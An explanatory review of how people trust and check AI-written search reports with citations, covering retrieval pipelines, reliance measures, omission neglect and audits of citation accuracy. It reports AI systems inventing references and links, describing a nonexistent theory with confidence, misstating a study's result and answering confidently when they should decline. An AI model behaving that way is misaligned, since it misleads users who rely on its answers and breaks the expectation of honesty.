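# Trust in AI-generated search reports with citations: how users check accuracy, judge objectivity and notice omissions

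## AI reports with citations, and the terms for trusting and checking them

A cited AI report is a text that an AI system writes from documents it retrieves and links to. It may be a paragraph at the top of a search page or several thousand words on a scientific question. Before such reports existed, people chose what to read from a list of search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes the change as a move from navigation, in which people choose among sources, to synthesis, in which they get one answer "delivered in one voice". Choosing sources took effort, but it gave people some idea of how many there were and whether they disagreed. The reader of a cited report sees only the sources that the system linked, and has to decide how much to trust the text.

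### The products in use

The most widely seen AI reports with citations are AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places on its search results page. Google said they reached more than 2 billion people in July 2025. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 65% of the queries phrased as questions and under 10% of the rest. The median Overview they collected linked to eight pages, and the average one contained about 13 separate factual claims.

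Chat search gives the same kind of answer inside a conversation, so the user can ask follow-up questions. Examples include ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, the Copilot answers in Microsoft's Bing and Google's AI Mode. Some companies also offer systems that spend minutes searching and return a long research report with many sections, such as Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Scholarly assistants such as Elicit, Consensus and OpenScholar search research papers. Elicit can also fill in a table by extracting an answer from every paper for each column the researcher names.

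The categories overlap. For example, Ai2 Scholar QA, a free scholarly assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, also writes long reports, which average about 2,400 words and take two and a half minutes.

### From question to report

Scholar QA is also the easiest of these systems to study, because its makers published the code. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the system. Google has published a rougher account of AI Overviews. Both systems use retrieval-augmented generation, also known as grounding, in which the system first fetches documents and a language model then writes from them instead of relying only on its training.

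An AI search system seldom searches only for the user's own words. Google's model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google's guide for website owners gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as possible extra searches. These queries limit what the report can cover. If none of them concerns soil, a page about soil may never come up. A false premise in the question can also go uncorrected. Aral and colleagues recall that when someone asked Perplexity and the Arc search engine about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, both described the theory with confidence and supplied references for it.

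**Retrieval.** A search can return only what its index holds. To appear in AI Overviews, a page must be in Google's index and its site must take part in the AI features. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that lets owners withdraw their sites from AI answers without affecting their rank in ordinary search. A page can therefore rank high in the ordinary results but be unavailable to the summary above them. Conversely, Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query. Scholar QA searches the full text of 11.7 million open-access papers and the abstracts of over 100 million. If a paper is not open access, the tool cannot retrieve findings that its abstract leaves out. Retrieval can also introduce errors by returning a page that is wrong or out of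 date.

**Selection.** Scholar QA retrieves up to 256 snippets and 20 abstracts. A second model scores each passage against the question and keeps the 50 with the highest scores, so a full search discards more than four fifths of its passages before any writing starts. A language model then goes through the remaining passages paper by paper, copies out the quotes that bear on the question, and drops any paper it classes as irrelevant. The second model's scoring favours passages that resemble the question, so it may exclude a caveat in a paper's discussion section that bears little resemblance to it. A quote can also mislead if the next sentence in the paper qualified it and wasn't copied.

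When Scholar QA writes a report, its model first lists themes without using the retrieved quotes, then assigns the quotes to themes. If a theme gets no quotes, the model writes that section from memory and labels it as such, so parts of a cited report may have no source document. Singh and colleagues allowed this after an earlier version, which had to keep to the quotes, failed to answer the question whenever retrieval went badly and only discussed what it had found.

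Even when the cited document exists, the model can misreport it. Aral and colleagues describe an example that researchers at the University of Washington noticed in Google's AI results, which stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who did *not* have the abortion. Qualifications are also easily lost when a model condenses a page of findings into one sentence.

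**Attaching the links.** Scholar QA's model cites as it writes. Google says its model composes the response from the search results and then links to pages that support it, according to a document quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google calls this corroboration. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service for software developers that accepts any finished text, whatever its origin, along with a set of reference facts. The service scores how well the facts support the text and supplies the references. A link added after the text is written is evidence that a page agrees with a sentence, but not that the sentence came from that page. The link may also lead to the wrong page, or to a page that covers only half of the sentence. Google doesn't link to every supporting page, since it weighs relevance and quality against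 a clear layout when it picks which to show.

Each step can introduce errors or drop material, but only the errors leave the reader something to check. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the record behind a grounded answer consists of the passages that informed it, the queries that fetched them and the place in the answer that each source supports. It doesn't include passages that were dropped, such as the one that ranked 51st.

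### What a citation looks like

The simplest citation is a number that refers to a list of sources. A link takes the reader to the source page. In AI Overviews, links appear as small icons in the text, as grouped cards or as an expandable row of cards, with site names and article titles.

Google keeps rearranging the links in its AI Overviews. In May 2026 it announced that it would place more links right beside the text they relate to (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). By November the first link in the text fell within the first third of an Overview only about half the time, down from over three quarters a few months before, according to figures reported in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026). That same month Google made the cards at the side of the Overview fully visible, where it had previously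 faded them out until the reader clicked (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*). The layout tested in an experiment may therefore no longer be in use a year later.

A preview card opens when the reader points at a link or clicks it. Google's version, on desktop computers, shows the name of the website or the title of the page. Google added it because people hesitated to click when they were unsure where a link led. This kind of card identifies the source but includes none of the evidence. Scholar QA's card often includes the passage that the model was given when it wrote the sentence, so the reader can compare the two without opening the paper.

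A highlighted snapshot is an excerpt or image of the source page with the supporting passage marked, so that the reader sees it in context. Some links do nearly the same thing on the source page itself. Xu and colleagues found that links in AI Overviews can carry a text fragment, a part of the web address that contains words from the cited passage. A browser that supports text fragments scrolls to those words and highlights them. Aral and colleagues want companies to make this the norm, so that readers can go from every nontrivial claim to a specific passage in one click. However, a reader taken straight to the right sentence has less reason to read the rest of the page.

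### Four separate judgements

A reader who asks whether a report is good may be asking whether its statements are true, whether the sources support them, whether the report is complete or whether it is impartial. A report can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

Whether a statement is true and whether its citations support it are separate questions. A report that faithfully repeats a newspaper's misprint makes a false statement that its source supports. One Overview in the collection of Xu and colleagues listed AXS, a ticketing site, as a place to get tickets for the Coachella festival. That may well be true, but no cited page mentioned AXS. Another Overview stated that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", but the cited page described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Sources can also conflict, as they did over whether the film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024,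 and a link to only one of them makes the answer look more certain than it is. Audits can measure how often each of these faults occurs.

Xu and colleagues label the AXS claim "omitted" because the source lacks what the report contains. This label can be confusing, since an omission ordinarily means that the report leaves out relevant material. A report's coverage is the share of relevant material it includes.

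An invented example shows how little the links reveal about coverage. Someone asks whether a town's new 20 mph speed limit has worked. The report has three statements:

- injuries fell by 12% in the first year, with a link to the council's study;
- average speeds fell by 2 mph, with a link to the same study;
- a residents' group welcomed the change, with a link to its press release.

All three are true, and the linked pages support them. But the report leaves out that injuries went back to their old level in the second year, according to the council's study, and that the local bus company had objected that its journeys now took longer. The report is accurate and well cited, but it is incomplete, and it is also one-sided because both missing facts count against the speed limit.

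A reader who opens the study to look for the 12% will find it, and will find the second-year figures by reading a few pages further. The bus company's objection isn't on any of the linked pages, so the reader would need to run a new search to find it.

Completeness and impartiality also differ. A brief report can leave out a great deal on every side and still be fair, while a long report that includes every position can favor one side by presenting its results as findings and the other side's as allegations. Perceived objectivity is how impartial readers take a report to be, and it can be high even when the report is slanted.

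### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is a reader's belief that a report is accurate, complete and fair. Researchers usually measure it by asking readers for ratings. Reliance is behaviour, namely accepting an answer or acting on it. Over-reliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. In research on automation, the older terms for these are misuse and disuse. Reliance is calibrated when the reader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

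Take an invented user who judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

User's accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers = (76 + 8) ÷ 100 = 84%

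The user's 84% accuracy is only four points higher than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Accuracy also depends on the system as much as on the user. Suppose the system improves until 95 answers in 100 are right, while the user still has 60% over-reliance and 5% under-reliance. The user's accuracy rises to about 92%, which is now worse than the 95% from accepting everything, because there are more right answers to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch. A study that gives only overall accuracy therefore leaves out most of what a reader would want to know about its participants.

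An experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows that people can accept more of an AI system's answers without reporting more trust in them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from science news articles. The researchers arranged for 70% of the answers to be right. One group of 54 people could consult the full article, and another 54 saw three retrieved passages. Afterwards, the groups rated their trust in the AI's answers at an average of 4.1 and 4.3 respectively on a seven-point scale, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the group with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, and the group with passages accepted 64.7%, which was a statistically significant difference.

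A rough breakdown of that gap can be calculated from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy. People with the full article accepted about 26% of the wrong answers and rejected about 9% of the right ones. People with passages accepted about 19% of the wrong answers and rejected about 16% of the right ones. The passages made people warier of right and wrong answers alike, but their trust ratings did not reflect this.

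Ratings and reliance can diverge like this because a rating is a single judgment of a tool, made after using it, while reliance is a series of decisions about particular answers, each of which depends on the evidence and time available. A lawyer may rate a tool highly but check every line because the job requires it, and a student with an essay due may copy an answer from a tool they think little of. Across all 162 participants in the experiment, including a third group, people who reported more trust still tended to accept more answers. The correlation was 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in acceptance unexplained.

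Calibrated reliance requires users to accept answers at the rate the answers are correct, but a matching rate is far from proof of it. Irons and colleagues treated 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate because 70% of the answers were right. Someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would also meet that target, yet would judge only 58% of them correctly on average.

All these measures count answers or statements that a person can accept or reject, so they don't capture omissions. A reader who accepts the three statements about the speed limit has an accuracy of 100% and no under-reliance. Over-reliance isn't possible here, because no statement was wrong. Yet this reader still comes away believing that the speed limit made the town's roads safer.

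## Why people check a source or leave it unchecked

Researchers have three explanations for why people open a source or leave it closed. Trust may make checking seem unnecessary, the sight of a citation may reassure people who never read the source, or people may weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. All three are consistent with low click rates, so click rates alone can't show which is right.

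### Trust as the absence of checking

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from mere reliance, holding that people can rely on objects but can trust only other people. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with a lecturer whose colleague walks past the door at five to noon every day. The lecturer can use this as a signal to leave for class, but has no grounds for complaint if the colleague doesn't appear one day. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed.

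Nguyen argues that one form of trust extends to objects, including search engines. It means relying on something without stopping to consider whether it will fail. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it in this sense, because they examine it before every step. On ordinary ground, the same person walks without thinking about it. This kind of trust is a disposition that comes in degrees, so a passing doubt doesn't end it. Nguyen thinks that people with limited time and attention can't do without it.

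Drawing on Baier's work, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that readers who trust an answer would leave its sources unchecked, much as a customer who trusts a mechanic lets them repair the car unsupervised. They tested this on a chatbot's answers. They also expected the opportunity to check to raise trust, even among people who never use it, so adding a link could raise trust even though opening it would suggest distrust.

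The prediction that people who trust a report check fewer of its sources can be tested only if researchers measure trust separately from checking, for example with a rating. If trust meant not checking, the prediction would be true by definition. People also skip checks for reasons other than trust. A reader who considers a report worthless has no reason to open its sources, and neither does one who doesn't care about the answer. The timing of the rating also matters, because a low rating given after a check may reflect what the reader found in the source.

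### Citations as cues

Social proof is the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide, as when a diner picks the busier of two restaurants. Ding and colleagues treat a citation as social proof because it suggests that an outside source endorses the answer. Citations should therefore raise trust even when nobody opens them, and five should raise it more than one.

Research on other AI systems gives the idea some support. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust an AI recommendation more, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was.

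A cue can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes Glassman's Google search for the probability of having twins by the mother's age. An AI-written answer at the top listed percentages, and a "People Also Ask" box further down listed the same ones in a slightly different format. Both had taken the percentages from the same website, but at a glance the box looked like independent confirmation of the answer.

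### Checking as a choice between costs and benefits

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reject the view that over-reliance is an inevitable product of the way people think. They argue that people choose, often without being aware of it, between making an effort and simply accepting the AI's answer, and that the choice depends on what each option costs and brings. For a cited report, the idea can be put as a condition. Checking is worthwhile when

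p × d × L > C

where

- p is the chance that the statement is wrong;
- d is the chance that checking reveals the error, if there is one;
- L is the loss from acting on the error;
- C is the cost of checking, mostly time.

A hypothetical reader who values an hour at £15 has two questions. One is what year a film came out, and the reader has bet £1 on the answer. The other is whether two medicines are safe to take together.

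| | Film | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that checking finds it (d) | 80% | 50% |
| Loss from acting on it (L) | £1 | £2,000 |
| Expected benefit (p × d × L) | 8p | £50 |
| Cost of checking (C) | 25p (1 minute) | £2.50 (10 minutes) |

The reader should check the statement about the medicines but not the one about the film, even though the film statement is twice as likely to be wrong and an error in it would be easier to find. Spending a minute checking the film would be worthwhile only if the bet exceeded about £3. If a highlighted snapshot cut that minute to five seconds, the cost would drop to about 2p and the check would be worthwhile, provided the snapshot showed enough of the page to reveal the error.

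Trust affects the condition through p, because readers have to rely on their own estimate of p. A reader who trusts the report enough to put the chance of an error about the medicines at 0.2% expects checking to bring a benefit of only £2, and so skips it. The two theories therefore overlap, but the cost-benefit account also predicts that people who trust a report equally will differ in how much they check, depending on what is at stake and how long checking takes.

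Leaving a source unchecked can be reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Measures of over-reliance don't account for this, because they depend only on whether the accepted answer was right. Fok and Weld call that outcome-graded reliance and prefer a strategy-graded measure, which counts accepting an answer as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but the outcome-graded measure counts it as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong.

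### Evidence that the cost of checking matters

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies scored 83.5%, so accepting every suggestion offered no advantage over working alone. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

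The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side and where following a marked route took far less effort than solving the maze. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no route. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version.

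A citation that leads to the top of a long web page is probably more like the written directions than the highlighted route. The comparison is imperfect because a maze contains all the evidence needed to judge the route, whereas a source page may be wrong.

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations help people decide only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. They compare this to colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match, where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick. They collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. In all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was true even without explanations. This evidence is weaker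 than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons when the results were already public.

Highlighting text doesn't always make an answer verifiable. In one example, a highlighted sentence giving Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is enough to establish where he was born, as long as the source is reliable. In another, a reviewer's highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show whether the review is positive, and the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Likewise, a highlighted passage in the council's study can show whether injuries fell by 12% in the first year, but not whether the speed limit worked.

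### Why checking sources misses omissions

Suppose 20 relevant findings exist on a question, and a report states 10 of them, each with a citation. A reader opens all 10 links and finds that every page supports the statement beside it, but the report still covers only half of the findings.

If a finding appears on none of the linked pages, d is zero, and so is the expected benefit of opening the links to look for it, however much is at stake. The reader needs a new search instead. At £15 an hour, a two-hour search costs £30, while opening ten links for a minute each costs £2.50. It is also unclear when to stop searching, because someone who discovers five of the missing findings can't tell that five more exist.

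An expensive search may still be worthwhile for a medical decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the report omits something that would change the decision, a 50% chance that the search would find it, and a £2,000 benefit from changing the decision. The expected benefit of searching is then £100. The reader has little basis for the 10% estimate, though. People sometimes discover that a statement they relied on was wrong and can adjust their estimate for the next report, but they are less likely to discover an omission.

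Fok and Weld propose, but didn't test, a variation on the maze that has the same difficulty. The AI names the nearest of three exits and draws the route to it. They expect the drawing to help little, because it shows that the exit can be reached but not that it is the nearest. Routes to all three exits would let people compare them. Similarly, a reader judging a report's coverage needs to compare the report with material it doesn't show.

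Opening a link can still reveal an omission if the missing material is on the page. When Glassman followed the link in her search about twins, she learned that the rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35 applied only to women using assisted reproductive technology. Clinics often transfer several embryos at once, which makes twins more common. The page also gave a higher rate for women under 35, which the answers had left out. Without it, a searcher could easily assume that younger women had fewer twins. The browser had scrolled to a highlighted passage, and the missing facts happened to be nearby.

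When Glassman searched for the recommended daily folate in pregnancy, two extracts on Google's results page differed tenfold. The contradiction led her to open both pages, where she found that the higher dose was only for pregnancies at greater risk of neural tube defects. The figures on twins had agreed, so she saw no sign of a problem on the results page. Two searches by one researcher can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an omission can be harder to notice when answers agree than when they contradict each other.

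### Whether people notice missing information

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read an article with three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The other groups read only one side's three arguments and the neutral point. The groups rated their information as equally adequate and felt equally competent to decide. Yet 55% of those who read the full article recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

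People with half the information were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for people who had all of it. Some of them then read the missing arguments. Their confidence fell, and as a group they recommended a merger about as often as people who had seen everything from the start. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that the school was fictional and that participants had no way of knowing they had only half the arguments. Participants were also curious to read a second article, rating their curiosity at 70 out of 100 on average.

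People can neglect missing information even when they know it exists. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with their guess, and always at least three numbers. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it.

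For example, a participant sees the number 130 and guesses "above". The computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, and so 70 on average, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. A substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers they could see.

Enke then tested whether people found it too hard to correct for the hidden numbers or simply never thought of them. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half. Both results suggest that many people hadn't thought of the hidden numbers. A reader busy following a long report may likewise not think about what it leaves out.

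Economic theory assumes that readers ask why something is missing. If restaurants with the top hygiene grade display it, customers will assume that the others have something to hide. The restaurants with the second-best grade then have a reason to display theirs, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game built on this logic. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Inferring bad news from silence also depends on the silent party knowing the facts. If an AI system never retrieved a finding, readers can't infer from its absence that the finding was unfavourable.

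People can also take silence to mean that there is nothing more to know. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* summarises experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues in which a teacher showed children one function of a toy that had several. These children played almost exclusively with that function, while children who had seen no demonstration were more likely to discover others. In a later experiment, reported in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, instruction narrowed preschoolers' exploration only when a demonstration came first.

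In *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018), children rated one teacher who was fully informative and one who left things out. Six- and seven-year-olds told the two apart in either order, but four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first. The younger children apparently needed a complete example for comparison, which someone reading a single cited report doesn't have.

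### Observations that would separate the theories

The clearest test of the cost-benefit account would give everyone the same report but vary the reward for judging it correctly and the effort needed to reach its sources. Participants would rate their trust in the report before they could open any links. If they checked more when the reward was higher and less when the effort was greater, while trust ratings stayed the same, reward and effort would explain some checking that trust doesn't. If people who trusted the report ignored its sources even when the reward was high and checking took two seconds, that would support the idea that trust stops people from considering whether to check.

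An experiment could test whether citations raise trust even when readers can't check them, by showing some readers the names of the sources with working links and others only the names. If trust rose equally in both groups, the appearance of support would be enough to raise it. A rise only among readers with working links would mean that the opportunity to check matters, as Ding and colleagues' first theory implies.

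Researchers would need a different experiment to study omissions, in which everyone reads a report that lacks half of the relevant findings. Some readers would get a reminder that findings might be missing, and others a ready-made list of further papers. If the reminder alone led people to search, they hadn't thought of the gap before. If only the list made a difference, the effort of searching would be the more likely obstacle. Researchers could also tell some readers that the report came from a company selling the product it discusses. Alert readers would then rate the same text as less complete.

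## Audits of citations: how often the sources support the text

Whether people trust AI reports too much depends on how reliable the reports are. Audits measure part of that reliability by comparing reports with the pages they cite. The share of statements that the cited pages support ranges from almost none to nearly nine in ten, partly because the systems differ and partly because the auditors chose to count different things.

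### How an audit works

Auditors put a set of questions to a system, save the reports and split each one into statements. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) treated every sentence as one statement. This is simple, but a sentence can contain several claims that need separate evidence. Xu and colleagues had a language model divide Google's AI Overviews into single claims, so a short Overview about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims about dates, venues and broadcasters. Auditors then download the cited pages, and a person or a language model judges whether they support each statement.

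Liu and colleagues defined two rates:

Citation recall = statements that their own citations fully support ÷ all statements

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

If two cited pages each support half of a statement and together support all of it, both citations count as accurate. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

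Take an invented report with four statements and three sources:

| Statement | Sources it cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A |
| 4 | none | none |

Recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, because only statements 1 and 3 cite a source that supports them. Precision is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Source C supports statement 2, but the report links that statement to B. An auditor who searches the whole source list will therefore find support for three of the four statements, or 75%. Auditors use both approaches, so the same report may score 50% in one audit and 75% in another.

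In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). These figures are now only of historical interest, but later auditors have kept the basic method, usually using a language model to judge whether the sources support the text.

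### Support in search answers and research reports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine systems as they stood on 27 August 2025. Four were the search modes of ChatGPT, You.com, Perplexity and Bing, and five were research agents from the same companies and Google. Each system received 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions from the website ProCon, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

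The audit has eight measures, which the researchers derived from complaints in an earlier interview study:

- **One-sided answers:** answers to debate questions that don't include statements both for and against the position in the question.
- **Overconfident answers:** one-sided answers whose wording also gets the top score for confidence.
- **Relevant statements:** the share of statements that help to answer the question.
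- **Uncited sources:** the share of listed sources that the text never cites.
- **Unsupported statements:** the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.
- **Source necessity:** the share of listed sources needed to back all the statements that have support.
- **Citation accuracy:** the share of citations that support their statement, much like citation precision.
- **Citation thoroughness:** the share of all possible accurate citations that the report actually gives. In the invented report above, this is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

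The results for the research agents and for GPT-5's search mode were as follows, in per cent:

| Measure | GPT-5 research | You.com research | Perplexity research | Copilot Think Deeper | Gemini research | GPT-5 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 41.1 |
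| Uncited sources | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 51.7 |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 | 58.9 |
| Source necessity | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 32.8 |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 | 31.4 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

Citation accuracy was between 40% and 68% for the search modes of Bing, You.com and Perplexity. You.com and Perplexity left between 23% and 47% of relevant statements unsupported. Their research modes, which take longer to search, had far higher rates of unsupported statements, so a longer search didn't reliably improve support.

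Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research reports averaged 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and about six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, a typical report had three or four accurate ones. But if sources supported only 2.5% of the relevant statements, just one report in six would contain even one supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem, so the rates above 90% are weak evidence. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

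Google's AI Overviews had much better results in spring 2026. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews and found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of them. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page the researchers could read. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

Unsupported claims tend to occur together in the same Overviews. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the Overviews, and fewer than half were supported in 2.7%. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of Overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has reason to check the rest.

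Xu and colleagues may have counted some supported claims as unsupported, because they didn't download pages from social media or video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every claim they marked unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also a problem, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, compared with 95% in health, although the health figure comes from 74 Overviews.

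Overviews that cited more credible websites were not much more faithful to those sources. Readers therefore can't assume that a respected newspaper supports a claim just because the newspaper is cited.

The 89% and the figures in DeepTRACE come from different kinds of questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure Google's advantage over its competitors. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport, and many of these have short factual answers. DeepTRACE used debate questions and experts' research questions, which require more interpretation.

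### One-sided and overconfident answers

GPT-5's research mode had the best citations in DeepTRACE, but 54.7% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. It produced a case for banning bottled water when the researchers asked why it should be banned, and a case against a ban when they asked why it shouldn't be. Someone who asked only one of these questions would get a long, well-cited report and might not realise that the same system would produce the opposite case if the question were reversed.

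Some of this is due to how the questions are worded. A list of reasons for a ban is a fair answer to "Why should we ban bottled water?", taken literally. However, the measure is lenient, because an answer needs only one statement on the other side to pass. A report with 30 statements for a ban and one against would count as balanced.

Cautious wording is a poor guide to whether an answer covers both sides. Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided answers to over 83% of debate questions and was very confident in more than 90% of its answers. Copilot's Think Deeper mode was one-sided even more often, at 94.8%, but none of its answers counted as overconfident.

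### Finding the source of a news story

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, started with news articles and tested whether AI search tools could identify them, whereas most audits start with a report and look for its sources. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article among its first three results.

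The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, according to Fortune (2025). TechStory reported error rates of 67% for ChatGPT Search and 94% for Grok 3. The tools were bad at declining to answer when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. They invented some links, and others led to copies of the article on other websites. A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company didn't guarantee a correct citation.

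These error rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. A link to a republished copy also lets readers check the wording, even if it credits the wrong publisher. The tools' tendency to name a source after a failed search is more widely relevant. Some of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, so declining to answer would sometimes have been right.

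### More references and more faults

A long list of references can make a report look well supported. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of references with their reliability in Chinese legal research reports on 72 tasks. Each citation received three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. The citation's reliability is the product of the three scores. For example, if a statute exists (1), but the report leaves out a key condition (0.5) and the statute supports only part of the claim (0.5), the citation scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

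Across nine systems and configurations, reports with more references tended to have less reliable ones, with a rank correlation of −0.92. Li and colleagues reject the conclusion that fewer citations are better. Legal reports need authorities to support their arguments, and each added statute or case could be wrong. Their scoring gives a report with no citations a perfect reliability score. Farui, a legal product they left out of the correlation because it cited so little, had the most reliable citations at 0.91, but scored only 0.40 for covering the required issues and 0.03 for legal evidence.

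Suppose one report has 20 citations, of which 80% are sound, and another has 50, of which 70% are sound. The second report has 35 sound citations instead of 16, but it also has 15 faulty ones instead of 4. Which report is better depends largely on whether someone will find the faulty citations.

The researchers also had a model revise its reports after seeing the three scores for each citation. Average reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.89, while the score for legal evidence fell only from 0.49 to 0.42. Removing citations to laws and cases that didn't exist, without the other two checks, raised reliability only to 0.81. These experiments are better evidence than the correlation, which has only nine data points, four of them from one model with different search tools.

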